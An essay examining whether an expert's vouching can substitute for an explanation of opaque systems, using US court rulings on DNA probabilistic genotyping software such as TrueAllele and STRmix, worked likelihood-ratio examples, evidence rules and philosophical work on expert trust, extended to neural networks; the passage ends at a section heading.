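# Can a human vouching for an opaque model substitute for the model explaining itself?

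## The software, the signer and the rules of proof

A system is opaque when the person relying on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. American courts regularly admit the output of such systems, usually because a qualified person vouches for it. This person, the signer, may be an expert witness, a certifying technician or a company officer, and states under oath or in a signed document that others can rely on the system or its result. An explanation, by contrast, is an account of how the system reached a particular output. Lawyers and computer scientists have long argued, mostly over breath testers and DNA software, about whether the signer's word can replace an explanation. The same argument now applies to AI models whose reasoning nobody, including their developers, can fully follow.

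A Pennsylvania firearms prosecution illustrates the arrangement. State police searching a bedroom found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identification and two loaded magazines. Their crime laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not state with scientific certainty whether any of it matched Anderson's. The police then sent the DNA profiles to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh, which ran them through its program TrueAllele. The program calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if some other Caucasian had. Anderson's lawyers asked the trial judge to exclude the number, and the company's founder, Mark Perlin, testified in support of it at a two-day hearing. After losing the motion, Anderson pleaded guilty and kept only his right to appeal, so no jury weighed the number. Judge Bove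 (2026) recounts these facts in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, the federal appeals court decision that upheld the evidence.

### What the signer is vouching for

A witness in Perlin's position can vouch for three things, and listeners easily take one for another.

A person who signs for the program's output may be vouching for any of three claims. The first is that the technicians followed their protocol, using the right swab, entering the right files and running the program with the prescribed settings. Records can prove this, and a person who has no idea how the program works can honestly swear to it. The second is that the program is generally reliable. Here the signer relies on validation studies, which test the system on samples whose true answers are known, and swears that the outputs were usually right. The third is that this output is right for reasons the signer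 can identify. For instance, the signer might say that a certain faint peak in the data comes from a person's DNA and not from the copying process, and that the final number would hardly change if the peak were attributed to copying instead.

Only the claim about reasons requires an explanation. An output can be wrong even when the program is generally reliable and the technicians followed procedure. Suppose a program errs once in a thousand cases. The same validation record supports the bad result and the 999 good ones, and the technicians may have followed the protocol every time. To identify the bad result, a signer needs something specific to that case in addition to the record.

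A defender of test records can fairly reply that courts should look at results from samples like the one in the case. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) say that how far to trust a DNA program in a given case depends on three facts about its tests: how many used samples of similar complexity, how the program performed on them, and how closely they resembled the sample at hand. A court facing a three-person mixture with very little DNA learns more from the error rate on such mixtures than from an overall rate. But that error rate still describes a class of cases, and Butler and colleagues concede that nobody can determine how accurate the program's number is in a specific case.

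The official terms do not help much with the distinction. A 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which Butler and colleagues adopt as a reference point, separates "foundational validity", meaning general reliability, from "validity as applied", meaning that the examiner applied the method properly in the case. The second is closer to a claim about procedure, although its name suggests a claim about the individual result.

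In forensic laboratories, too, a statement about procedure can be mistaken for one about reliability. Each US forensic laboratory has a DNA technical leader who declares a method fit for purpose, and auditors then check the laboratory against FBI standards. According to Butler and colleagues, the auditors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the laboratory did accuracy studies and mixture studies. The audit has no way to judge how well the method performed in those studies. An analyst who testifies that the laboratory uses a "validated" method may therefore be vouching only that the studies were done, while the jury takes the testimony to be about their results.

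### Kinds of opacity

How much a signer could explain about a system depends on why it is opaque. In the 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the reader's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the way machine-learning algorithms operate at scale and the way people reason. A court order can force disclosure and a paid expert can supply the missing skill, but neither helps when nobody understands the process.

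DNA software has the first two problems. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, noted that Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program, as a trade secret. Few judges or jurors could read the code if they had it, and Bove begins the Anderson opinion by warning readers who dislike jargon to "buckle up". But people chose every formula in such a program and can defend their choices, and the developers of some competing programs publish their code. A specialist with full access and enough time could trace how the program reached a result.

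A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is different because training, not a programmer, sets its numerical weights. Even a reader who has all the weights does not know why the network produced a given output, and the developer may also keep them private. When Perlin vouches for TrueAllele, his word replaces an explanation that somebody could give, but when a signer vouches for a neural network, there may be no such explanation that anyone has.

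### How probabilistic genotyping works

TrueAllele is one of several programs for probabilistic genotyping, which is the use of a statistical model to judge whether a person's DNA is in a mixed or faint sample.

Forensic laboratories examine twenty or more fixed places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus, a short genetic sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Each version is called an allele, so 12 repeats is one allele and 13 is another. Everyone has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, and the pair is the person's genotype there. The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci millions of times, and an instrument sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks on a chart. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height is roughly proportional to the amount of copied DNA.

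One person's DNA should produce at most two peaks at a locus, and an analyst can often compare the chart with a suspect's profile by eye. Three peaks suggest a mixture, but different mixtures could produce them. One person may have contributed two of the alleles and another the third, or three people may each have contributed one. Contributors may also share alleles, so that a single peak contains DNA from several of them. Even counting the contributors gets harder as their number grows.

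Faint samples add more errors. An allele in the sample may fail to appear in the chart (drop-out), and an allele from stray DNA may appear in it (drop-in). Copying also produces "stutter", small false peaks that typically lie one repeat away from a real allele and can look exactly like DNA from someone who left only a little. A laboratory that tests the same faint mixture twice may get two different charts.

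Older methods required the analyst to treat each possible genotype as either present or absent. The most common statistic in the United States, the combined probability of inclusion, relied on the assumption that no contributor's alleles were missing from the chart. That assumption often fails with faint samples.

Probabilistic genotyping replaces the yes or no with weights. The analyst still makes several choices beforehand, usually a height below which peaks do not count, the number of contributors, the hypotheses to compare, and a database of how common each allele is in the relevant population. The program then tries combinations of genotypes that could have made up the mixture. It calculates how probable the observed peaks would be under each combination and gives more weight to combinations that account for the peaks well. In "continuous" programs such as TrueAllele and its main competitor,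 STRmix, the calculation also covers how much DNA each person left, how stutter behaves and, in some models, how far the DNA has degraded. There are too many combinations to try them all, so some programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possibilities partly at random and spends most of its time among those that fit best. The share of time it spends on a combination is that combination's weight.

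The last step brings in the suspect. The program compares the suspect's genotype with the weighted candidates and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true:

LR = Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)

Here E is the DNA evidence. H1 is typically "the suspect and some unknown people contributed", and H2 is "only unknown people unrelated to the suspect contributed".

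### A worked likelihood ratio

In the simplest case, the sample is clean and comes from one person. At one locus, both the sample and the suspect have alleles A and B, whose frequencies in the population are 0.1 and 0.2. A person can inherit A from the mother and B from the father, or the reverse, so the genotype's expected frequency is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the suspect is the source, the laboratory is certain to see A and B, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. If an unrelated stranger is the source, the chance of seeing them is 0.04, so the ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. For a clean single-source sample, the ratio is the reciprocal of the chance that a random person would match, as explained in a footnote to the New Jersey ruling.

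Suppose instead that the sample is ambiguous. The person who left it certainly has allele A, but the other allele could be B or C, where C has a frequency of 0.3. The genotype A,C has a frequency of 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the program gives A,B a weight of 0.8 and A,C a weight of 0.2, the denominator becomes the weighted average (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.06) = 0.044. A suspect with A,B gets a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.044, or about 18, and a suspect with A,C gets 0.2 / 0.044, or about 4.5. The weights determine which suspect the evidence implicates more strongly, so an explanation of the result would have to include how the program arrived at 0.8.

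If the loci are independent, their ratios multiply. Two loci at 25 each give 625, five give 9,765,625, and it would take ten to exceed the 11.5 trillion of the Anderson case. Over twenty loci, an average factor of about 4.5 is enough to reach that figure, so a very large ratio can come from modest evidence at each locus. Errors multiply in the same way. If a program made each of twenty factors a tenth too large, the product would be almost seven times too large. If it doubled each factor, the product would be about a million times too large.

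The analyst's hypotheses can change the likelihood ratio just as much. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example in which the same two-locus data give a ratio of 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim's DNA is in the mixture, 2,895 under a basic calculation without that assumption, 1,144 after a small correction for shared ancestry, and 8 if the alternative source is the suspect's untested brother. Each ratio correctly answers a different question, and Butler and colleagues conclude that for any given sample there is "no single, true likelihood ratio". Tests on known samples can show whether a program's ratios favor the correct hypothesis, but not what the ratio in a case should have been. So a signer who swears that "the number is right" claims more than any test could confirm, though one who swears that the program rarely implicates people whose DNA is absent may be justified.

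Nor is the ratio the probability of guilt, or even the probability that the DNA is the suspect's. To get from one to the other, a juror needs prior odds, meaning the odds on the suspect before the DNA evidence:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose that, before the test, the suspect is no more likely to be the source than any of 10,000 other people. The prior odds are then 1 to 10,000. A second juror, who has heard strong evidence of another kind, might start from even odds. With a ratio of 25 at every locus, they would end up here:

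| Loci | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the suspect is the source, from prior odds of 1 to 10,000 | The same, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.25% | 96% |
| 3 | 15,625 | 61% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 99.9% | 99.99999% |

The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For example, a cow will almost certainly have four legs, but an animal with four legs need not be a cow. The mistake is easy to make in speech. Bove at one point correctly states the Anderson ratio as a comparison of how probable the mixture is under each hypothesis. Elsewhere, Bove quotes the government's expert calling a match "11.5 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match", which a juror could well hear as the odds that the DNA was Anderson's.

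If a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion is sound, the prior odds hardly matter. The main concern is then whether the program, its inputs or the laboratory's handling of the sample went wrong, and the ratio does not include the chance of most such mistakes. The ratio also concerns only whose DNA is in the sample. DNA can reach an object without its owner touching it, and whether the owner committed an offense is for the jury to decide and, according to Butler and colleagues, never for the scientist.

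### The rules of evidence

Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. Courts, allows ordinary witnesses to testify only to matters of personal knowledge, but it exempts expert testimony. The exemption allows the signer to testify, since no one has personal knowledge of whose cells were on the gun. For expert testimony, a judge instead decides whether the expert's method is good enough for a jury to hear about.

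In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required a scientific method to have gained "general acceptance" in its field. Some state courts still apply this test, and New Jersey's were applying it to TrueAllele in 2021. The judge in effect asks other specialists to vouch for the method, so the ruling depends heavily on which specialists count as the field.

**Daubert and Rule 702.** In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts, and judges now assess the method themselves. The usual factors are whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use and, still, general acceptance. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) contains the current test. It requires the side offering a qualified expert to show that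 it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets four conditions: it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last condition comes closest to a demand for reasons, but a court can find it satisfied by evidence that a trained analyst followed the protocol.

Rule 703 allows an expert to base an opinion on facts or data that the expert did not gather, even inadmissible ones if experts in the field would reasonably rely on them. A DNA analyst can therefore base an opinion on a program's output without having written the program or knowing its code.

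Before a court admits any exhibit, the side offering it must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) gives one way to do this for the product of a machine, which is to describe the process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". The wording mixes authenticity with accuracy, since a printout can be genuine and still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only nineteen federal opinions since 2020 that discuss authentication under the rule, and the side offering the evidence had used the rule in just two of them. The committee that drafts the federal rules agrees that the provision fits badly among rules on authenticity, and would keep AI output away from it through a draft Rule 707, which is not in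 force.

Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to authenticate a record generated by an electronic process with a written certificate, so no witness has to appear for that purpose. The opponent must get notice and can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay or, in a criminal case, the right to question witnesses. Some judges read these certificates closely. In one of the cases the *Texas Law Review* essay collects, a federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. But even a certificate that addresses accuracy only has to cover the process, so the signer can comply without explaining why the machine produced that particular record.

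## The case that a qualified expert and a test record are enough

The case for accepting the signer's word rests on three premises. People can judge a method by its results. They can test those results without knowing how the method works, if they know the right answers from another source. And a qualified person can report the tests, say whether they apply to the case at hand, and answer questions about them. If all three hold, a court can rely on an output that nobody has explained to it.

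Medicine supports the premise about results. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions", a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer although its mechanism remains uncertain. Trials have also shown that some treatments that made sense in theory are useless or harmful. London concluded that insisting on explanations could hurt patients if it meant using less accurate systems, and that hospitals should instead demand proof that a system is accurate at the specific task they give it. But a doctor often sees whether the patient gets better, whereas a court seldom learns whose DNA was really on a gun, so the court's confidence has to come almost entirely from earlier tests.

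For DNA programs, such tests are easy to design. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals decision about TrueAllele's competitor STRmix, describes one with two invented people. A laboratory makes a mixture that contains Aaron's DNA but not Britney's. A low likelihood ratio for Aaron is a false negative, and a high one for Britney is a false positive. With enough mixtures, the laboratory can calculate error rates without looking inside the program.

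Experts already rely on test records when they use ordinary instruments. A chemist can swear to a weight without being able to repair the balance, because the laboratory regularly checks the balance against a reference weight. The comparison with DNA software is good but has two weaknesses. First, a reference weight has a known mass, but no DNA mixture has a true likelihood ratio to check the program's number against. Second, somebody understands how the balance works, even if the chemist does not. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, similarly observes that scientists trust microscopes partly because their makers apply the laws of optics, and partly because other trained people can dispute what a user claims to have seen.

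### The record in the Anderson case

Bove's opinion for the Third Circuit in *United States v. Anderson* (2026) applies this position in unusual detail. Without a match from the state laboratory, the government relied on TrueAllele's figure of 11.5 trillion and on Perlin's testimony. Anderson called two computer scientists, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews, who said TrueAllele was not reliable by the established principles of software engineering. Judge Matthew Brann of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania sided with the government in *United States v. Anderson* (2023), and the Third Circuit affirmed.

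The government listed 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight had passed peer review, and Perlin had co-written seven of them. One of the peer-reviewed studies covered mixtures of DNA from up to ten people, which are more complex than the mixture on the gun. Cybergenetics had also run the Anderson data through five programs from unaffiliated developers, and each produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's.

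The government's main error figure, a false-positive rate of 0.005%, came from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014). The study compared each of 101 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from evidence in Virginia criminal cases with 10,000 randomly generated profiles from each of three ethnic populations. Any likelihood ratio above 1 counted as a false positive. About three million comparisons produced 133 false positives, and the rate was just under 0.005% in the population with the most. The largest false ratio was about 6,000, far below the trillions. By comparison, Perlin testified that human examiners wrongly include people 2% to 6% of the time. The random profiles represented unrelated people, however, so the figure does not cover a suspect's brother or a laboratory mistake.

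Perlin also offered an error rate of one in 146 trillion for this particular result, meaning the chance that a person whose DNA was not on the gun would score as high as Anderson did. Brann declined to count the figure as an error rate for the method because it did not measure how often TrueAllele is wrong across cases. He also agreed with Anderson that it came from the same mathematics and program that the defense was questioning. If the statistical model were faulty, this number would be faulty too. The Third Circuit nevertheless repeated the number when discussing TrueAllele's low error rates, without mentioning Brann's objection.

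### What the defense received, and what it did not

The Third Circuit gave great weight to the opportunities that Anderson's lawyers had to test the program themselves. They had:

- the algorithm, meaning the mathematical procedure that the program carries out
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, along with the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university research laboratory
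- records of tests on the server that separates mixtures and on the software that calculates the ratios
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes
- the results from the five other programs

The defense did not get the source code. Bove reasoned that the question under Daubert was whether the method could be tested, and the defense could test it by running the program. In Bove's view, the code was "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implemented an algorithm the defense already had, and any request for more documents belonged under the rules of criminal discovery. It also hurt the defense that one of its experts had examined TrueAllele's code in an earlier case, under a protective order, and did not connect any specific fault in it to the objections in this one. The defense had offered evidence that software contains an average of six errors per thousand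 lines, but the court regarded this as speculation without a link to TrueAllele.

This is a good answer to a defendant who says he had no means of challenging the program, but it is less convincing about the code itself. A program can fail to do what its algorithm specifies, and testing reveals the failure only if a test sample triggers it. The New Jersey court in the Pickett case ordered access to the code, while New York's highest court, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), accepted TrueAllele without it.

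Anderson's experts also argued that computer scientists do not generally accept TrueAllele. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification, not computer science. In an earlier case on fingerprints, it had treated "forensic identification" as the relevant field. Almost every science uses software, so the court could not see when computer scientists' acceptance would stop being relevant if it counted in this case. The court found ample acceptance in forensic DNA identification. Perlin testified that about 400 organizations had used TrueAllele over more than 25 years, that over 250 criminal defense teams had used it, and that courts had admitted it in 37 cases.

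The concern about where to stop is reasonable, but the choice of field largely decided the question. Forensic geneticists are well placed to judge whether a statistical model suits DNA data, but it takes software engineers to judge whether the code carries out that model correctly, and the ruling leaves out their doubts.

The ruling was also limited to whether a jury could hear the evidence. Bove called TrueAllele "reliable enough" for that and noted that the standard for admitting evidence is lower than the standard for being correct. A judge could therefore accept the whole opinion and still think the 11.5 trillion figure was wrong.

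### STRmix in the Sixth Circuit

The Third Circuit said it agreed with substantially all of the *Gissantaner* opinion from five years earlier. In that case, Michigan police found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The state laboratory analyzed the DNA on the pistol with STRmix, which attributed 7% of the DNA, or eight or nine cells, to a third contributor and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the result. According to Duke Law (2020), the judge's main concern was that the laboratory had not properly validated the program for samples this complex.

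The Sixth Circuit reversed. It found that the laboratory had tested mixtures with even smaller contributions, including one in which the minor contributor supplied 3.2% of the DNA. More than fifty peer-reviewed articles had addressed STRmix, at least two by people unconnected to its development. When one study tested the profiles of 300,000 people who were not in the mixture, the program wrongly included about 1% of them, mostly with low ratios. The trial judge had objected that developers should not validate their own program. The appeals court answered that independent studies help but Daubert does not require them.

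One passage in the opinion complicates the claim that a record and a witness are enough. Since most judges and jurors cannot follow such software, the Sixth Circuit called it "imperative that qualified individuals explain how the program works" and make sure that its results are reliable. The court was asking for an explanation of the method, which is less than an explanation of the particular output. STRmix's developers can explain their method, but the developers of a neural network could describe little beyond its training and its tests.

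In the Michigan case, the software's creator was also more separate from the people who tested and ran it. A civil servant in New Zealand created STRmix, a state laboratory tested its own copy, and an analyst at that laboratory ran the sample. In Anderson's case, the Pennsylvania laboratory only prepared the DNA data, and Cybergenetics did the rest.

Judges sometimes exclude DNA evidence under the same rules. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case summary from the American association of criminal defense lawyers, describes one such ruling from a federal court in New York in 2025. Six biological relatives had used the same comforter, which made the analysis unusually hard, and the judge found gaps in what that particular laboratory could do. Successful challenges to TrueAllele itself are much harder to find. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists more than fifty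 admissions after a challenge, and nine appeals, all of which the company's side won.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

"Epistemic Dependence", a 1985 article by the philosopher John Hardwig, is a classic defense of the premise that a qualified person can stand in for the evidence. Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reason to believe the claim too, even without learning the expert's reasons or being able to understand them. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Jurors can hardly avoid taking an expert's word if physicists have to take one another's.

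Hardwig's argument works only if somebody at the end of the chain has the reasons. Perlin has seen the tests of TrueAllele, so he can have good reasons for saying that it is generally reliable. The same could be true of someone who has thoroughly tested a neural network. But there may be nobody who has the evidence to say that the network reached a particular output for sound reasons.

Hardwig also leaves the layperson with the problem of which expert to believe when two disagree. Alvin Goldman took this up in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. Applied to the Anderson record, they give a mixed result:

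| Goldman's evidence | What the Anderson record contains | Does it favor Perlin? |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Two days of testimony from both sides, with a discussion of error rates that the trial judge found "less than clear" | Partly |
| Agreement from other experts | Wide acceptance among forensic DNA specialists, objections from computer scientists | Partly |
| Other people's assessments of the experts, including credentials | Peer-reviewed papers for Perlin; a professorship and over 150 publications for Matthews | No clear advantage |
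| Interests and biases | Perlin founded the company that owns the program | No |
| Track record | 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005% | Yes |

Goldman warned that agreement among experts adds little when they have not reached their views independently. Brann cited one of the eight peer-reviewed studies, by Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins, as the work of Virginia's forensic department alone. But Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood had also written the 2014 error-rate paper with Perlin, so their later study may be sound, but it is not fully independent of him.

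According to a footnote in Brann's opinion, the state police first asked Cybergenetics for a free analysis and agreed to pay for a report after the company had given them an initial match statistic. Nothing in either opinion suggests that anyone adjusted the statistic, but a company that works this way has a commercial reason to hope that its free results will be useful to the police.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Tests on laboratory mixtures come close to this, because a juror who knows nothing about Markov chains can understand that Britney's DNA was not in the tube. Casework doesn't allow this check, because nobody learns the true answer afterwards. For the same reason, the 37 earlier admissions are not part of TrueAllele's track record in Goldman's sense. The judges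 in those cases decided that juries could hear the number and never found out whether it was right.

The test record is the only kind of evidence that clearly favors Perlin. But most of the published record comes from papers he helped write, and his financial interest is the weakest part of his case. A novice who follows Goldman's advice therefore has to ask who did the testing as well as what the track record shows.

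### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have also developed a theory on which nobody has to follow a computer's steps in order to be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, were writing about scientific simulations, which can involve so many steps that no human could check them all. They started from an older idea of Goldman's, process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, can be put as follows:

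If S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. S does not have to know how m works, and in the standard theory S does not even need grounds for thinking m is reliable. Durán and Formanek found this too permissive and required researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. Their stricter version suits a courtroom better, since the side offering the evidence has to show that the program is reliable.

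Durán and Formanek named four sources of reliability, and the Anderson record has something under each: validation studies, robustness (agreement between differently built models, which the five other programs supplied), a history of use, and an expert. They called expert knowledge by itself "a rather weak source", because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic, and placed more trust in verification and validation. Validation compares results with the world, while verification checks that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model, which usually means examining the code. Their theory therefore supports the test record more than the expert who signs. They also valued verification, a kind of check that the Third Circuit did not think Anderson's experts needed to make. But the theory doesn't specify who should verify the program, so a developer could argue that in-house verification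 is enough.

Good test results can also mislead. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented a neural network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that this accuracy didn't justify them in believing that anybody is a criminal, because criminality is a social and legal category and no accepted science connects it to facial features. In his later version of the theory, a system's reliability depends on its technical performance, its connection to established science, and scrutiny by other people. This version moves well away from the simple premise that people can judge a method by its results.

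Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, applied the theory to neural networks that compare faces and voices for criminal cases. They concluded that experts can be justified in relying on these systems, because scientists know that faces and voices carry identifying information and a laboratory can test the network on recordings that resemble those in the case. Jurors and judges are like people who consult a weather forecast, who have to trust the forecasters but do not need to learn physics. But weather forecasts get checked every day, so the public can see whether that trust is deserved. Durán and colleagues also concede that DNA software won acceptance partly because statisticians understand what every parameter in its model represents, which nobody can say of a deep neural network. This weakens the DNA rulings as a precedent for AI, because the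 judges accepted test results for programs whose general workings people could already explain.

Other philosophers dispute how much opacity the theory should tolerate. Julian Newman argued that well-designed software is not opaque, and that researchers who cannot follow their own programs should adopt better engineering practices. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering deliberately hides details so that a programmer can work on one part without thinking about the others. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, describes applications of the theory to machine learning as attempts to answer or get around the problem of opacity. According to *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024), a person's trust in an AI system is justified only if the process of assessing the system is reliable. In court, that process is the hearing before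 the judge, and nobody knows the error rate of those hearings. Durán and Formanek anticipated this regress but admitted that they could not say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

### When the developer is the signer

The obvious objection to the Anderson ruling is that Perlin was vouching for his own work. A signer is most useful when they have examined the system independently and have something to lose by being wrong. Perlin had plenty to lose, but he wasn't independent, because he founded the company and co-authored most of its peer-reviewed studies.

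The Third Circuit replied that his authorship was a subject for cross-examination at trial and was "of little consequence" for admissibility, because anonymous, independent scientists had reviewed the papers. The Sixth Circuit had gone further in the STRmix case and said that even a for-profit developer would not make a program less reliable. It observed that private companies produce many medical breakthroughs, including COVID-19 vaccines.

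Inventors normally test their own inventions, and a rule against hearing from them would exclude the people who know the most. But the vaccine comparison leaves out regulators, who examine a manufacturer's trial data before the public can get the vaccine. No federal agency has to approve a DNA program before a laboratory uses it. Peer review is a weaker safeguard. The journals' reviewers did not have access to TrueAllele or its code, and Matthews testified that reviewers do not ask whether software is reliable enough for a particular court case. Brann acknowledged that this might be true but said peer review was only one factor among several.

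The remaining check is cross-examination, in which a competent lawyer can make sure the jury knows about Perlin's financial interest and that his name is on seven of the eight papers. But cross-examination cannot supply an independent test, and a lawyer who wants one has to find an expert with the time and money to run it. Anderson pleaded guilty, so no jury heard even the lawyer's questions.

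## The case that opponents must be able to inspect the system

A lawyer can cross-examine a signer only about faults that somebody has found. A program's developers are best placed to find them but have little reason to look for anything that would embarrass them in court, and a laboratory that finds a fault may have to reopen old cases. The accused has a strong reason to look, so people who hold this second position want courts to provide the means as well: the source code, the records of how the developers built and tested the program, and an expert who can run it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, bases this demand on an accused person's right to examine and challenge the evidence. Under this position, the program does not have to explain itself as long as an opposing expert can examine thoroughly how it works.

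Ordinary software improves partly because customers complain. LaCambra, Matthews and Walsh (2018), writing for defense lawyers, pointed out that the people whom forensic software affects most have no say in whether anyone uses it and few chances to review it. Its users may not notice faults either. According to *A secret algorithm is transforming DNA evidence*, a 2021 news feature, a Virginia judge asked Lisa Schiermeier-Wood, a state scientist who co-authored two of the TrueAllele studies, whether she could independently reproduce the program's results. "It would take me years to try," she answered, and she doubted she could do it. She also testified that she would be unable to detect low-level errors in its analysis. She could honestly vouch only for her laboratory's procedure and the program's test record.

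### State v. Pickett

One night in April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. The shots killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Conventional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of the DNA in two specimens from the mask. The samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's software, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask, and did not link Ferrara to anything.

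No New Jersey appeals court had yet considered TrueAllele, and the state asked for a hearing under the Frye test. Perlin testified for two days in the spring of 2019. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code, the other software it depends on, and the records of its design, testing and bugs. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who later testified for Anderson, supported the request with a 24-page declaration. He explained that such a program contains a hierarchy of models with dozens or hundreds of parameters that each affect how it behaves. He needed to read, compile and run the code, and to consult biologists and statisticians while he worked. Perlin replied in his own declaration that the code was immaterial to the case. The trial judge sided with him in June 2020.

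The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision on February 3, 2021. Judge Fasciale wrote that without access, the accused was left "blindly accepting the company's assertions as to its reliability", and that the trial judge could not make an informed decision about reliability either.

The court's main concern was that the code might not carry out the method correctly. Upturn (2020), a group that works on technology and justice, argued in its brief that software engineering can introduce fatal flaws even when the science is sound. None of TrueAllele's validation studies had examined the code, and Upturn told the court that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than all the studies the state had cited. No test can compare a likelihood ratio with a true value, so the judges considered examining the code the closest substitute.

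Eighteen courts had already refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges gave that number little weight because many of the later rulings relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, made when there were only two published studies, both co-written by Perlin. They called the result a "house of cards". They also counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance TrueAllele needed, which the Third Circuit refused to do five years later.

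The ruling does not entitle every defendant to source code. The defense must show a "particularized need", and the trial judge weighs four factors:

- **A rational basis for the order**, including how far expert testimony supports it. Pickett had Adams's declaration and the errors already known in FST (New York City's DNA program), STRmix and the Alcotest breath tester.
- **How specific the request is.** Pickett's lawyers had itemized what they wanted, down to crash reports and version numbers.
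- **The means of protecting the company's property.** Courts elsewhere had released similar code under protective orders, which let named people see secret material if they keep it secret.
- **Anything else particular to the case.** The court cited the lack of a true likelihood ratio and the mixture of scientific disciplines in the program.

The two appeals courts disagree most sharply about the first factor. The Third Circuit dismissed general evidence about software bugs because Anderson's experts had not tied it to TrueAllele. The New Jersey court accepted such evidence when the defense was asking for access, which seems right, since an expert can hardly identify the faulty line in code they have never seen. But the defense can still fail on this factor. In an earlier case about BULLETTRAX, a ballistics imaging device, the New Jersey court set aside an order for the algorithms because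 nothing in the record showed why the defense needed them.

### After the ruling

The appeals court sent the case back with instructions to order disclosure, and the trial judge, Patrick Arre, signed a protective order on March 1, 2021. Three days later, the New Jersey Supreme Court paused the proceedings while it considered whether to hear the state's appeal. The Attorney General of New Jersey supported the appeal in the *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, complaining that the appeals judges had in effect demanded proof that TrueAllele was infallible. Defense lawyers had already cited the ruling to request the code of unrelated software in a child pornography case.

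Later that year, according to the 2021 news feature, prosecutors withdrew the TrueAllele evidence instead of going ahead with the review. Pickett no longer had to contest the program's result, but the dispute over whether the code was sound remained unsettled. The withdrawal may have hurt the prosecution less than it would have in Anderson's case, because conventional analysis had already tied Pickett to the mask.

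### Trade secrets against the accused

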